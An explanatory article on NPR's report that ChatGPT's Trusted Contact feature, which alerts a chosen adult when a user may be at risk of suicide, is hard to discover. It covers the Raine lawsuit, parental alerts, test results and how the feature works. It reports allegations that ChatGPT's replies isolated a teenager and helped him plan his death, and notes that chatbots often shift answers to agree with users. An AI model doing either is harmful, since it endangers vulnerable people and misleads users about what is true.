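# NPR's report that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is hard to find

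## ChatGPT, suicidal users and the feature NPR looked for

Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature for adults at risk of suicide, lets a user name one person whom OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, may notify if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. Four months after its launch, the feature was still hard to find, according to *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, which the American public broadcaster NPR published on 14 September 2026. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, uses ChatGPT and had never received an alert about the feature, and a colleague who opened a new account for the story saw no mention of it while signing up.

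In August 2026, NPR reported on a young woman who used an older version of ChatGPT as a therapist and died by suicide in 2024. That story was NPR's first to describe Trusted Contact, and Chatterjee then tried to find out how ordinary users would learn about the feature before they needed it.

### A general chatbot with users in distress

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI released it in 2022 and by September 2026 claimed more than a billion weekly users, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). People use it to search, write and program. OpenAI does not sell it as health care, and no agency regulates it as such.

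OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledged that users bring ChatGPT "deeply personal decisions" and look to it for life advice, coaching and support, and that, at such a scale, people in serious mental distress sometimes use it. When Trusted Contact appeared, Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* said the use of ChatGPT as a "digital therapist" was common and growing. Clinics usually ask new patients for an emergency contact, but new ChatGPT users give little more than an email address.

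Suicidal ideation is thinking about suicide, planning is working out how to do it, and intent is meaning to do it. These do not always occur together, and many people have suicidal thoughts without ever forming a plan. OpenAI has used its own terms to describe when its software or staff respond. In August 2025 it wrote of directing people who express "suicidal intent" to professional help. A month later it offered to alert parents at signs of "acute distress", and the threshold for Trusted Contact is a "serious safety concern". The posts that introduced these phrases did not define them in clinical terms, so it is unclear whether someone who thinks about suicide every day but has no plan would meet these thresholds.

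OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people at risk in the United States to 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which they can call or text. British users are referred to the charity Samaritans, and users elsewhere to an international directory of helplines. After a referral, the person in distress still has to contact the helpline. With Trusted Contact, OpenAI itself contacts a second person, but only if the user has already turned the feature on.

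### The Raine lawsuit and an idea without a date

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in San Francisco. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16. The suit claimed wrongful death, product liability and negligence, and was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines allege that Adam began by using ChatGPT for homework, that it became his confidant, and that its replies isolated him from his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages and that the company never stopped the conversations.

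In a court filing that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. A judge has since coordinated the case with a dozen others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August 2026 the court was still deciding which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported.

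The two sides disagree about what ChatGPT's replies did to Adam, but in April 2025 ChatGPT had no function for alerting a parent or anyone else close to a user. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the Raines ask the court to require parental controls and reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal ideation, among other measures. That is a low threshold, since ideation includes thoughts without any plan or intent. They do not ask for an equivalent of Trusted Contact for adults. They also argue that ChatGPT in effect practiced psychology, which a person in California may not do without a license.

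That idea came from OpenAI, in a post on 26 August, the day of the suit. Most of the post described ChatGPT's existing safeguards and where they fell short. OpenAI conceded, for example, that they can weaken in long conversations, so a user who gets a hotline number early on might, many messages later, get an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The post also described human review, but only for users who seemed to be planning to harm other people. OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

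OpenAI then described two ideas for future features involving people close to the user. It was "exploring" one-click messages or calls to saved emergency contacts, with suggested wording to make it easier to start the conversation. It was also "considering" letting users opt in to having ChatGPT contact a designated person for them in severe cases. Unlike the first idea, this would allow a message to go out without the user doing anything further after opting in. Trusted Contact is essentially the second idea.

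On 26 August 2025, OpenAI said publicly that it might let users name an emergency contact. It had not built the feature or given a date for it, so "promise" is a strong word for the statement.

A week later, OpenAI came a little closer to a commitment. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), dated 2 September, previewed the company's plans for the next 120 days and included a single line listing connections to trusted contacts as one of four areas of work. OpenAI said it would try to launch "as many of these improvements as possible this year". Only the protections for teenagers came with details and a one-month deadline.

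It is hard to tell how far the lawsuit drove any of this. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to speak sooner. In September, it wrote that it had begun building tools for families earlier in the year. The cases evidently hastened the announcement, but the public record contains little beyond OpenAI's own account to show whether they changed what it went on to build.

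### Notifications for parents

On 29 September 2025 OpenAI began notifying parents when a teenager with a linked account showed signs of acute distress, but it still had nothing comparable for adults or for teenagers without linked accounts.

A parent and teenager link their accounts when one sends an invitation and the other accepts it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). If the software then detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the situation, and OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone alert if the team sees signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepted that this would sometimes raise a false alarm and judged that better than staying silent. The notifications turn on automatically once the accounts are linked, according to Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls*, and parents could at that time expect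 one within hours.

Parents first had to know that ChatGPT's parental controls existed and then look for them in its settings, where Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) said they were located. Emily Cherkin, a Seattle parent and campaigner on classroom technology, told Consumer Reports that such a design "still puts the burden on parents", who have to set, block or opt out of things by hand. Teenagers could also get round the controls by opening another account or using ChatGPT without logging in. A year later, NPR made part of the same complaint when it reported that Trusted Contact was hard to find.

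Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, had advised OpenAI on the parental controls, and one of its directors called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's announcement. Between July and September 2026, the organization tested whether the notifications arrived. In one experiment, its testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no history, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as one of four fictional teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none triggered a notification, although all contained explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating.

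Longer testing on two other linked accounts, both registered to 13-year-olds, went somewhat better. Over several weeks the testers sent 1,440 prompts. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 792 of them called for a crisis resource such as a hotline. Four notifications arrived. Two came before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. The two that came after the launch arrived within an hour, but neither included the time of the conversation that triggered it.

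Common Sense Media concluded that notifications depend more on a long history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of any single one. This may be right, but the accounts that produced notifications were paid and the new accounts were free, so the type of subscription could also explain the difference. OpenAI also told the testers that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before any notification can go out, a condition it has since added to a help page. Some of the new accounts had passed three hours and still produced no notifications, so the delay cannot be the whole explanation. The testers also could not see whether the software missed these conversations or a staff member read them and decided against an alert.

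The firmer, practical finding is that a parent who has linked the accounts and receives no alert cannot assume that all is well. It is uncertain how far this applies to adults, since Trusted Contact grew out of the parental notifications but may use different thresholds.

### Trusted Contact for adults

OpenAI began offering Trusted Contact to adults on 7 May 2026. In September, NPR found that the feature was not part of signing up. The launch came more than eight months after the August 2025 post, and the 120-day period OpenAI had previewed had ended at the end of December.

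OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), presented the feature as an extension of the parental notifications to anyone over 18. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, and the feature does nothing unless that person accepts the invitation within a week. After that, automated monitoring followed by human review determines whether a notification goes out. OpenAI had introduced this review of conversations about self-harm for teenagers, and it now also covered adults who enrolled. OpenAI said the feature does not replace professional care or crisis services, and ChatGPT continues to refer people to helplines.

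The post also gave a reason for leaving the choice to the user. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, which worked with OpenAI on the feature, said that people find it easier to turn to someone in a crisis if they have picked that person beforehand and the decision was their own. The argument is strong in the case of adults. Most would object if a software company told a relative about their private conversations without asking first, and some might stop confiding in anything.

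In its August plan, OpenAI was exploring whether teenagers, with parental oversight, could designate their own emergency contact. The feature it later launched for teenagers instead notifies the linked parent, and the one it launched in May lets only adults choose a contact. Under either announcement, a 16-year-old has no option to have an aunt or a teacher notified instead of a parent.

A worried parent can look up the parental controls and send a teenager the invitation, but a worried friend or spouse can't set up Trusted Contact for an adult, because only the user can name a contact. The person at risk has to learn that the feature exists, find it in the settings, and ask someone to take on the role.

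## What NPR tested and what it found

On 27 July 2026, Rhitu Chatterjee explained Trusted Contact to a host on NPR radio (NPR, 2026), using the example of adding her best friend. This was three weeks before the August article that NPR counts as its first report on the subject. When she went looking for the feature in September, she wanted to find out how other users learn about it from ChatGPT, and whether they learn early enough to sign up before a crisis.

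### The test

Chatterjee, her editor and several other ChatGPT users they asked had never received an alert about Trusted Contact, according to NPR. OpenAI might still have been telling new users about it when they signed up, so Megan Lim, a producer on NPR's news program *All Things Considered* who had never used ChatGPT, volunteered to open an account on her phone.

The app took Lim through creating an account and choosing a voice without mentioning Trusted Contact. When the voice asked what she would like to chat about, Lim asked whether ChatGPT had a Trusted Contact feature for people with mental health issues, and when it offered the feature. ChatGPT replied that it saw no general feature for that scenario and that she might be "thinking of another app".

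Chatterjee answered that they meant OpenAI's ChatGPT. ChatGPT then agreed that the feature exists. It said the feature is for serious safety concerns, not general stress, and that users turn it on themselves in the app's settings. When Chatterjee asked what happens if a user has never heard of it, ChatGPT replied, "Nothing happens," because the feature is opt-in and has to be set up in advance. Without that setup, ChatGPT can't notify anyone, even when the risk is serious. It can still respond supportively, such as by urging the person to contact a loved one or 988.

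Lim's wording may have contributed to the first answer. She asked about people with mental health issues in general, but OpenAI built Trusted Contact specifically for conversations about suicide that suggest serious danger. The first half of the reply is therefore defensible if read very literally. The suggestion that she had the wrong app was mistaken, and a user who believed it would have stopped looking for the feature.

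A chatbot's answer about itself is weak evidence of what its app contains. ChatGPT generates answers from patterns in its training data, instructions from OpenAI, and sometimes a web search. It can easily get a four-month-old feature wrong unless OpenAI gives it current information about the app. Its answers also vary between conversations, and NPR reported only one conversation. The second answer isn't more trustworthy for being a correction, because chatbots often change their answers to agree with a user who contradicts them. Only OpenAI's documentation confirms that the second answer was right.

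The test also involved few people. Suppose NPR asked five existing users, OpenAI had shown a notice to half of all users, and everyone who saw it remembered it. The chance that none of the five had seen it would be about 3 percent. If OpenAI had shown the notice to one user in ten, the chance would be about 59 percent. NPR's result therefore makes a notice to most users unlikely, but NPR could easily have missed a notice to a small group. The real uncertainty is larger because the people NPR asked were not a random sample and some may have dismissed a notice and forgotten it.

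People who join an app in the same week generally see much the same screens, so Lim's single sign-up is reasonable evidence of what other new users saw. But OpenAI releases many features gradually, and another new user could have seen something different.

### OpenAI's reply

Lim was apparently speaking with ChatGPT, not typing. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR by email that Trusted Contact isn't available in ChatGPT voice, though the company is working on it. Raila said that when someone is typing and ChatGPT detects suicidal thoughts and significant emotional distress, it "may" tell the user to set up the feature.

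NPR therefore seems to have questioned ChatGPT in voice mode, where the feature doesn't work. This doesn't affect the finding about the sign-up screens, which came before the choice of a voice. The conversation is harder to generalize from, because voice mode has run on its own models since July 2026, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) call GPT-Live, and a typed question might have produced a better answer.

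It is also unclear from NPR's report of Raila's email what "isn't available" covers. It could mean only that ChatGPT won't suggest or explain the feature aloud. It could also mean that nothing a user says aloud can lead to a notification, which would be much more serious. An enrolled user might then talk to ChatGPT wrongly believing that a friend would be notified in a crisis.

Either way, the gap affects many people. About 150 million people a week were using ChatGPT's voice mode in July, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026). That is up to about 15 percent of all weekly users, though most of the 150 million probably also type.

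On 23 August 2026, OpenAI's main help page on the feature, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, did not mention the gap. Its section on availability covered age, country and account type, but not voice. In the same section, OpenAI told users to ask ChatGPT to check their trusted contact status or to explain how to manage a trusted contact in the settings. The 6 June version of the page lacks this instruction, so OpenAI added it between then and 23 August, at least three weeks before NPR published its report.

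Lim asked whether the feature existed. Her question differed slightly from the one OpenAI recommends, since the help page is written for people who already know the feature exists. Still, anyone following OpenAI's advice would expect ChatGPT to recognize the name. In Lim's conversation, it did so only after Chatterjee contradicted it.

Raila's "may" is just as vague. NPR reported no figure for how often ChatGPT makes the suggestion, and its test could not have measured this because nobody in it posed as a user in distress. Common Sense Media's testers did pose as teenagers in crisis, but they were looking for notifications to parents.

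Timing is also a problem. According to Raila, the suggestion comes when a user is already having suicidal thoughts and is very upset. The user then has to name someone and wait up to a week for that person to accept. A friend who accepts within minutes might still help that night, but otherwise the suggestion is mainly useful for a later crisis. That has some value, but it falls well short of what Chatterjee wanted, a way for people to hear about the feature while they were well.

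ChatGPT's other advice to users at risk can sound similar to the Trusted Contact feature. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Raila described how ChatGPT encourages people to contact "a trusted person or mental-health professional". The user decides whom to call, and OpenAI doesn't send that person anything.

### Changes since September

OpenAI has updated ChatGPT's voice mode several times since NPR's report, apparently without adding Trusted Contact. *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* (Hall, 2026) describes the changes of 23 September, nine days after the report. Voice users got newer models, plugins for services such as email, calendar and Slack, and access to ChatGPT Work, an agent that carries out longer tasks. Hall does not list Trusted Contact among the changes.

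The release notes suggest the same. Up to 30 October, their only entry on Trusted Contact is dated 7 May, although OpenAI reported another round of voice changes on 15 October. The entries for 10 to 13 November in OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a partly Filipino edition of the notes, contain nothing on the feature either. In one of them, OpenAI wrote that use of voice had almost doubled since July and that it would retire its older voice modes on 11 December. If the gap remains, it probably affects more conversations now than it did when Raila wrote to NPR.

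As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI had begun telling new users about Trusted Contact or had extended it to voice. This is weak evidence that neither had happened, because OpenAI doesn't announce every change. It updated its help page with the line about asking ChatGPT but didn't mention this in the release notes, and it could also change what the app shows new users without announcing it.

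In principle, OpenAI could display a link to the Trusted Contact setting during voice conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* says that when a plugin needs permission to act, the user has to approve it on the screen. Monitoring speech for signs of danger may be harder. NPR's account of Raila's answer includes no reason for the delay and no date.

### Three meanings of "hard to find"

The phrase "hard to find" comes from the headline under which the San Diego station KPBS carried the report, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026). The headline at the New York station WNYC was a question about where users can find the feature. "Hard to find" could mean that nobody tells users the feature exists, that they can't locate it when they look, or that they can't complete the set-up. These problems have different remedies, and NPR's evidence is much stronger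 for some than for others.

NPR's report is strongest on the claim that nobody tells users about the feature, and OpenAI's announcements fit what Chatterjee and Lim found. In its release notes for 7 May, OpenAI wrote that users can choose a trusted contact in settings, but it didn't mention alerting users to the option. A month later, it announced an upgrade to ChatGPT's memory, which carries details over from earlier chats, and promised to notify users inside the product when the upgrade reached them. OpenAI evidently has a way to tell people about new features.

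On 21 September, a week after NPR's report, OpenAI began rolling out a Privacy Center, a page that gathers information on privacy, memory, data use and account security, with links to the relevant settings. The announcement doesn't list Trusted Contact among the page's topics. The feature may not belong there, since it is a safety feature, but a similar page for safety settings would give people one way to find it.

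NPR offers much less evidence that people can't find the feature when they look for it. According to OpenAI's instructions, Trusted Contact has its own entry in the settings menu, and NPR doesn't describe anyone who looked there and failed to find it. ChatGPT did give a wrong answer when asked about the feature, which matters because many people will ask the chatbot, and OpenAI recommends something close to that. But this was one answer, apparently given by voice, and ChatGPT gave the right location moments later.

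On the set-up itself, the evidence in NPR's report mostly runs the other way. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who heads the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, tried the feature for NPR. She found the steps "quite simple" and the language easy to follow for the most part. She thought she might have struggled with the process if she had been very upset, but overall she "felt okay". (The nonprofit is among the resources that OpenAI recommends on its page about crisis helplines, though nothing in her remarks suggests that this influenced her.)

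Her description matches OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. The user opens the settings, selects Trusted contact and then "Add contact", enters a name, an email address and optionally a phone number, ticks a consent box and saves.

In its summary of the story, NPR warned that the set-up "may prove challenging to someone in crisis", which goes somewhat further than Whiteside did. She works in suicide prevention, was calm when she tried it, and was guessing how it might feel to someone in a worse state. Her guess is plausible, but confirming it would require a test with people who have been in that state. OpenAI also recommends talking to the person before adding them as a contact, and for many people that conversation is likely to be harder than anything in the settings menu.

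The headline is fair if "hard to find" means that users are unlikely to come across the feature unless they already know about it. NPR did not show that people who look for it in the settings can't find it or can't set it up.

### The argument behind the report

NPR's report implies an argument about why this matters, although Chatterjee doesn't lay it out step by step. What follows is a reconstruction.

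1. More than a million ChatGPT users a week are at risk of suicide.
2. Contact with someone they trust helps to protect people at risk.
3. Trusted Contact can bring such contact about.
4. It can do so only for people who set it up beforehand.
5. OpenAI tells few people that the feature exists.

Therefore most of the users at risk get nothing from it.

The fourth step is the most certain, because the feature is opt-in. The fifth is based on NPR's test, which has the limits already described, and on the lack of any announcement that OpenAI was telling users about the feature more widely.

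The first step is imprecise. NPR estimated the figure from data that OpenAI released in the fall of 2025, and the figure covers users who discuss suicide and self-harm. Some of them may be in no danger, and other users who are in danger may never raise the subject with ChatGPT.

NPR relied on specialists for the second and third steps. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, called human connection a "huge protective factor" and described Trusted Contact as another opportunity to provide it. But she pointed out that a chatbot can't replicate the work a patient does with a trained mental health provider to identify the right people to contact. The feature accepts any adult the user names, if that person agrees.

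Whiteside had some evidence that people want such a feature. Earlier in 2026, she and her colleagues held focus groups with members of their peer support groups, who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived suicide attempts, and asked how chatbots could serve them better. The participants wanted to name someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly, which supports telling people about the feature early. But Whiteside said they wanted somebody "they could reach out to" when their thoughts became overwhelming, whereas with Trusted Contact, OpenAI initiates the contact. Some participants might welcome that, but others might not have had it in mind. The participants also already valued human support in a crisis, so their interest may not be typical.

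Even if all five steps hold and few users at risk are told about Trusted Contact, it doesn't quite follow that few are enrolled. People can hear of it from the news, a friend or a therapist, and ChatGPT may suggest it to some of those in distress. The conclusion assumes that these other routes bring in only a small share of the users at risk. That seems likely for an optional setting, but NPR's test doesn't measure it. Raila told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

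"Nothing from it" also refers only to Trusted Contact. People who don't know about the feature because OpenAI hasn't publicized it can still get other support. ChatGPT directs people to helplines whether or not they have a trusted contact, and OpenAI may show a short message such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in" when its systems detect a possible concern.

Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and that those who have never told anyone about these thoughts may be more reluctant to name a contact when a chatbot suggests it. Even if OpenAI showed the feature to every new user, some of the people who most need it might still decline. Lockman wasn't sure that a chatbot can help a person overcome that reluctance.

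## How Trusted Contact works, step by step

A user who overcomes the reluctance Lockman described still depends on a friend, software and a stranger at OpenAI. OpenAI described the process in its launch post and several help pages, and the process has probably changed little since. The October and November entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — یادداشت‌های انتشار* (2026), a partly Persian edition of the release notes, don't mention Trusted Contact.

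### Eligibility and the invitation

Trusted Contact works only on personal accounts, not on the Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts that employers and universities provide. It is available in most countries and territories. The user and the contact must both be at least 18. In South Korea the contact must be at least 19, and the user probably must be too, since OpenAI attaches the same footnote to both age rules. Each account can have only one trusted contact, so there is no second person to notify if the first is unavailable.

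Once the user has saved the contact's details in the settings, ChatGPT sends an invitation by email, text message, WhatsApp or inside the app. The method depends on which details it has, so OpenAI strongly recommends giving a phone number as well as the required email address. The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account. According to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*, the person has a week to open the invitation, read an explanation of the role and select "Accept".

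The invitation gives the user's name and an email address or phone number so that the two can talk about it. It contains nothing from the user's conversations. A friend who isn't expecting the invitation may still wonder what is wrong, and OpenAI recommends talking to them before sending it. For example, it suggests asking whether the friend would feel comfortable getting in touch after receiving a message that the user might be having a hard time.

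If the friend declines, ignores the invitation or is too young, the user learns only that this person can't be their trusted contact at the moment, and ChatGPT encourages them to pick someone else. The vague message spares the friend some embarrassment, but the user can't tell a refusal from an overlooked email. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that an invitation the contact doesn't accept could cause "additional interpersonal stress", which can worsen the user's mental health.

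A user also can't add someone again after that person has actively declined, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. The rule doesn't seem to apply to an invitation that expires, so a friend who is unsure would do better to let the week pass, and say so, than to decline.

To correct a contact's phone number, the user has to remove the contact and add them again. The contact gets a notice of the removal and then a new invitation, and the feature stays inactive until they accept. A contact who wants to withdraw after accepting has to write to OpenAI's support team, and the removal can take up to a week.

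### From a flagged conversation to a notification

Once the contact has accepted, automated monitoring looks for conversations in which the enrolled user may be talking about suicide in a way that indicates a serious safety concern. When it flags one, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the trusted contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to that person and suggests ways to start the conversation. If the user doesn't receive this warning, the conversation doesn't go to human review and OpenAI doesn't notify the contact.

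The warning lets the user tell the friend in their own words, which some people may find easier when the alternative is a message from a software company. But the user also learns, at a very bad moment, that a stranger may be about to read the conversation. Users can remove their trusted contact at any time, though OpenAI's instructions don't cover what happens if someone does so during a review.

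A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour but doesn't guarantee it. That hour doesn't include the time before the software flags a conversation or the time before the contact looks at their phone. The similar process for parents has sometimes been much slower, taking three days in one of Common Sense Media's tests.

If the reviewers decide there may be a serious safety concern, ChatGPT notifies the contact by email, text message or WhatsApp, or in the app. OpenAI describes no further step, such as checking whether the contact has read the message, sending another or trying someone else. For teenagers, OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was working on how to reach emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. Its instructions for Trusted Contact include no equivalent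 for adults.

OpenAI tells users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service or a crisis response system, and that they should not rely on it alone for their safety.

### What the notification discloses

OpenAI's sample notification tells the contact that OpenAI recently detected a conversation in which the named user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. It says the contact is being notified because the user listed them, and that they can now reach out. It also says that checking in can make a real difference, but that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe or acting as a counselor. It warns that OpenAI's systems can misread a conversation and may not reflect how the user feels now, and recommends emergency services or a helpline if the contact fears for the user's immediate safety.

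The notification doesn't include any of the conversation. The sample also leaves out when the conversation took place, whether the user mentioned a plan, how ChatGPT replied and where the user is. Leaving out the conversation protects the user's privacy, and many people would never enroll if a friend could read what they had typed. Leaving out the time is harder to justify, because the contact can see when the message arrived but not how long before that the user was in distress. The missing location matters if the contact decides to call emergency services and doesn't know where the user is.

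Even so, the message reveals a lot, because for many people the fact that they discussed suicide is the most private part of the conversation. If the contact can't reach the user, OpenAI suggests trying another way to contact them, and then considering whether another trusted person could check on them. That is sensible advice in an emergency, but someone the user never chose may also find out.

OpenAI also advises contacts to find a private moment, listen, and ask directly about suicide if they are worried. It says research has found that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts or behavior. It advises against making the person feel guilty, such as by telling them how much their death would hurt others. If the person is willing, the contact can offer to call or text a crisis line with them.

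OpenAI also collects information about the contact, even if that person has never used an OpenAI product. The user provides the contact's name, email address and possibly phone number, and OpenAI records whether the contact accepted, declined or let the invitation expire. OpenAI says it uses these details to run the feature and keep it secure. It may share them with service providers, and with the authorities where the law requires it.

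### Self-harm or suicide?

OpenAI has described the trigger in two ways. In its launch post, it referred to users who may have discussed harming themselves, and to notifications saying that self-harm had come up. In its help pages, it refers to suicide. OpenAI also used the word "suicide" in its release notes on the day of the launch, so the difference isn't simply the result of a later narrowing of the feature. In August, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila still described the notification to NPR in terms of self-harm.

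Self-harm is the broader term because it includes injuring oneself without any wish to die, which some people do to cope with distress. A user who does this, isn't suicidal, and enrolled after reading the launch post may be counting on a notification that will never go out if OpenAI applies the wording of its help pages. If OpenAI instead applies the wording of the launch post and sends the sample text, her friend will read that she discussed suicide when she didn't. The friend would be more frightened than the facts warranted, and the user might well turn the feature off.

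The help pages are probably the better guide, since they are more detailed and contain the text that contacts may receive. Both descriptions require a serious safety concern, so they should lead to the same result in most cases. But many people injure themselves without wanting to die, so OpenAI should say whether the feature covers them.

### How it differs from similar measures

People could easily confuse Trusted Contact with several other ways of getting help to someone in danger. It differs from them mainly in who has to act, who chose the person receiving the message, and what that person learns.

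| Measure | Who acts | Who chose the recipient | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact | OpenAI, after automated monitoring and human review | The user, in advance | That the user may have discussed suicide in a worrying way, but nothing from the conversation |
| Helpline message in ChatGPT | The user, who has to call, text or chat | The user, from the services ChatGPT shows | Only what the user decides to say |
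| Parental notification | OpenAI, after automated monitoring and human review | Parent and teenager, by linking their accounts | That the teenager may be in distress, but not the conversation |
| Emergency contact on a phone | Usually the owner, by starting an emergency call | The owner, in advance | Often that the owner called for help, and where they are |
| Call to the police | Anyone who is worried | The caller | Whatever the caller reports |

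ChatGPT users are most likely to see the helpline message. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* says it can appear when OpenAI's systems detect content that may relate to mental or emotional distress, a much lower threshold than a serious safety concern. OpenAI works with ThroughLine to show services near the user. It doesn't share conversations with those services, and their counselors can't see the user's account. A user who sees "Help is available" and does nothing has therefore not alerted anyone.

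Parental notifications are the feature most like Trusted Contact, and in both cases the recipient can't read the conversations. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says parents are notified only in certain situations and receive only the information needed to support their teenager. The main difference is that an adult using Trusted Contact freely chooses the recipient.

OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police in August 2025. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company refers cases to law enforcement "when appropriate", but the passage is largely about violence. OpenAI does not call the police as part of Trusted Contact. It tells contacts to call emergency services if they believe the person is in immediate danger.

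### An example

Suppose Ana, who is 34, adds her friend Ben as her Trusted Contact on a Sunday in March. She has already told him about it, so he recognizes the invitation and accepts on Tuesday. The feature is now active, and nothing happens for three months.

One evening in June, Ana types several messages about suicide. At 11:10 p.m., automated monitoring flags the conversation. ChatGPT tells her that OpenAI may notify Ben, and suggests a few words she could send him herself. She starts a message and deletes it. A reviewer reads the conversation and decides at 11:50 that it may indicate a serious safety concern. OpenAI then sends Ben an email and a text message.

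Ben is still awake. He calls, and Ana answers. He says he has been thinking about her and asks how she is, and later asks directly whether she is having thoughts of suicide. They call 988 together. Ben never sees what Ana typed, but she tells him about it herself.

In this case the feature works roughly as OpenAI intends, but 40 minutes still pass between the flag and the notification. If Ben had gone to bed at 11:30 with his phone on silent, he might not have read the message until seven in the morning.

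### Where the process can stop

Ana's evening could have gone differently at almost any stage.

1. The user never sets up the feature. This is probably the most common case, given how optional settings usually fare.
2. The friend declines the invitation or lets it expire, and the user doesn't ask anyone else.
3. The user talks to ChatGPT where the feature doesn't apply, such as on a second account or a work account. The same may be true of voice mode, where OpenAI told NPR the feature isn't available.
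4. Automated monitoring flags nothing, either because the user reveals little or because the software misses the signs.
5. The reviewer reads the conversation and decides against a notification.
6. The contact is asleep, has changed their number or takes the message for spam.
7. The contact reads the message but can't reach the user.

Each stage depends on the one before, so modest losses add up. Suppose enrolled users in serious danger type on the enrolled account 90 percent of the time, the software flags 80 percent of those conversations, reviewers approve a notification for 80 percent of the flagged ones, and 60 percent of contacts see the message within an hour. The contact would then see the message within an hour in about 35 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6). These rates are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse.

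A success rate of a third could still be very valuable to people who would otherwise have told no one. But at that rate, a trusted contact who has heard nothing couldn't assume that their friend is well.

### The second-account objection

Wilcox called Trusted Contact a step in the right direction, though "kind of a small step". Among other objections, she told NPR that a user can easily get around it by using another account that has no trusted contact.

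On 30 October 2026, OpenAI made it easier to use a second account by letting people stay signed in to two accounts in its phone apps and switch between them. Each account keeps its own settings, including the trusted contact. Since July, anyone in the European Economic Area has also been able to message ChatGPT on WhatsApp without an account, and someone without an account can't name a trusted contact.

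Switching to a second account matters more for someone who enrolled while well but no longer wants the friend to know when a crisis comes. It changes nothing for a person who never wanted anyone notified, because they can leave the feature off. This is a serious gap because the people in Whiteside's focus groups wanted to choose a contact in advance for the times when they would be thinking less clearly. ChatGPT's warning before human review may prompt some enrolled users to continue elsewhere. But dropping the warning would be a poor solution because users would not be told that strangers were reading their conversations.

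Others will switch accounts for ordinary reasons, such as keeping work and private life apart, and may not realize that their contact covers only one account. When OpenAI bans someone for a serious offense, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, so it has some way to connect accounts. Applying one trusted contact to all of a user's accounts would close part of the gap, but it would also mean notifying a friend about a conversation on an account where the user had never opted in. Reminding people to add their contact when they sign in to a second account would be simpler and leave the choice with them.

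More broadly, Wilcox complained that the feature puts the responsibility back on the user. She would rather see AI companies work with services such as 988 so that a trained counselor could join the conversation right away, as Chatterjee reported in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (2026). This help would not depend on the user having chosen a contact months earlier or on a friend being awake.

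### What users get without a trusted contact

An adult who hasn't enrolled gets support only from ChatGPT unless they contact someone. ChatGPT gives supportive replies, refers them to helplines and perhaps shows the helpline message or suggests setting up Trusted Contact. They don't get Trusted Contact's review, because it follows a warning about notifying a contact and they don't have one.

NPR's August report describes a case from before the feature existed. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT responded with a six-step plan that included seeing a therapist, contacting 988 and writing down the phone numbers of trusted friends and family. It is unclear whether she ever contacted 988. She died by suicide in February 2025, according to that report (NPR's September story gives the year as 2024). Her mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR that Rottenberg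 was unable to act on much of the advice and probably found it easy to ignore because it came as a long list of bullet points.

Rottenberg had not told her parents, her best friend or her therapist how serious her thoughts were. Trusted Contact might have sent one of them a message, but only if she had been willing to name that person beforehand.

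## What "more than a million users a week" counts

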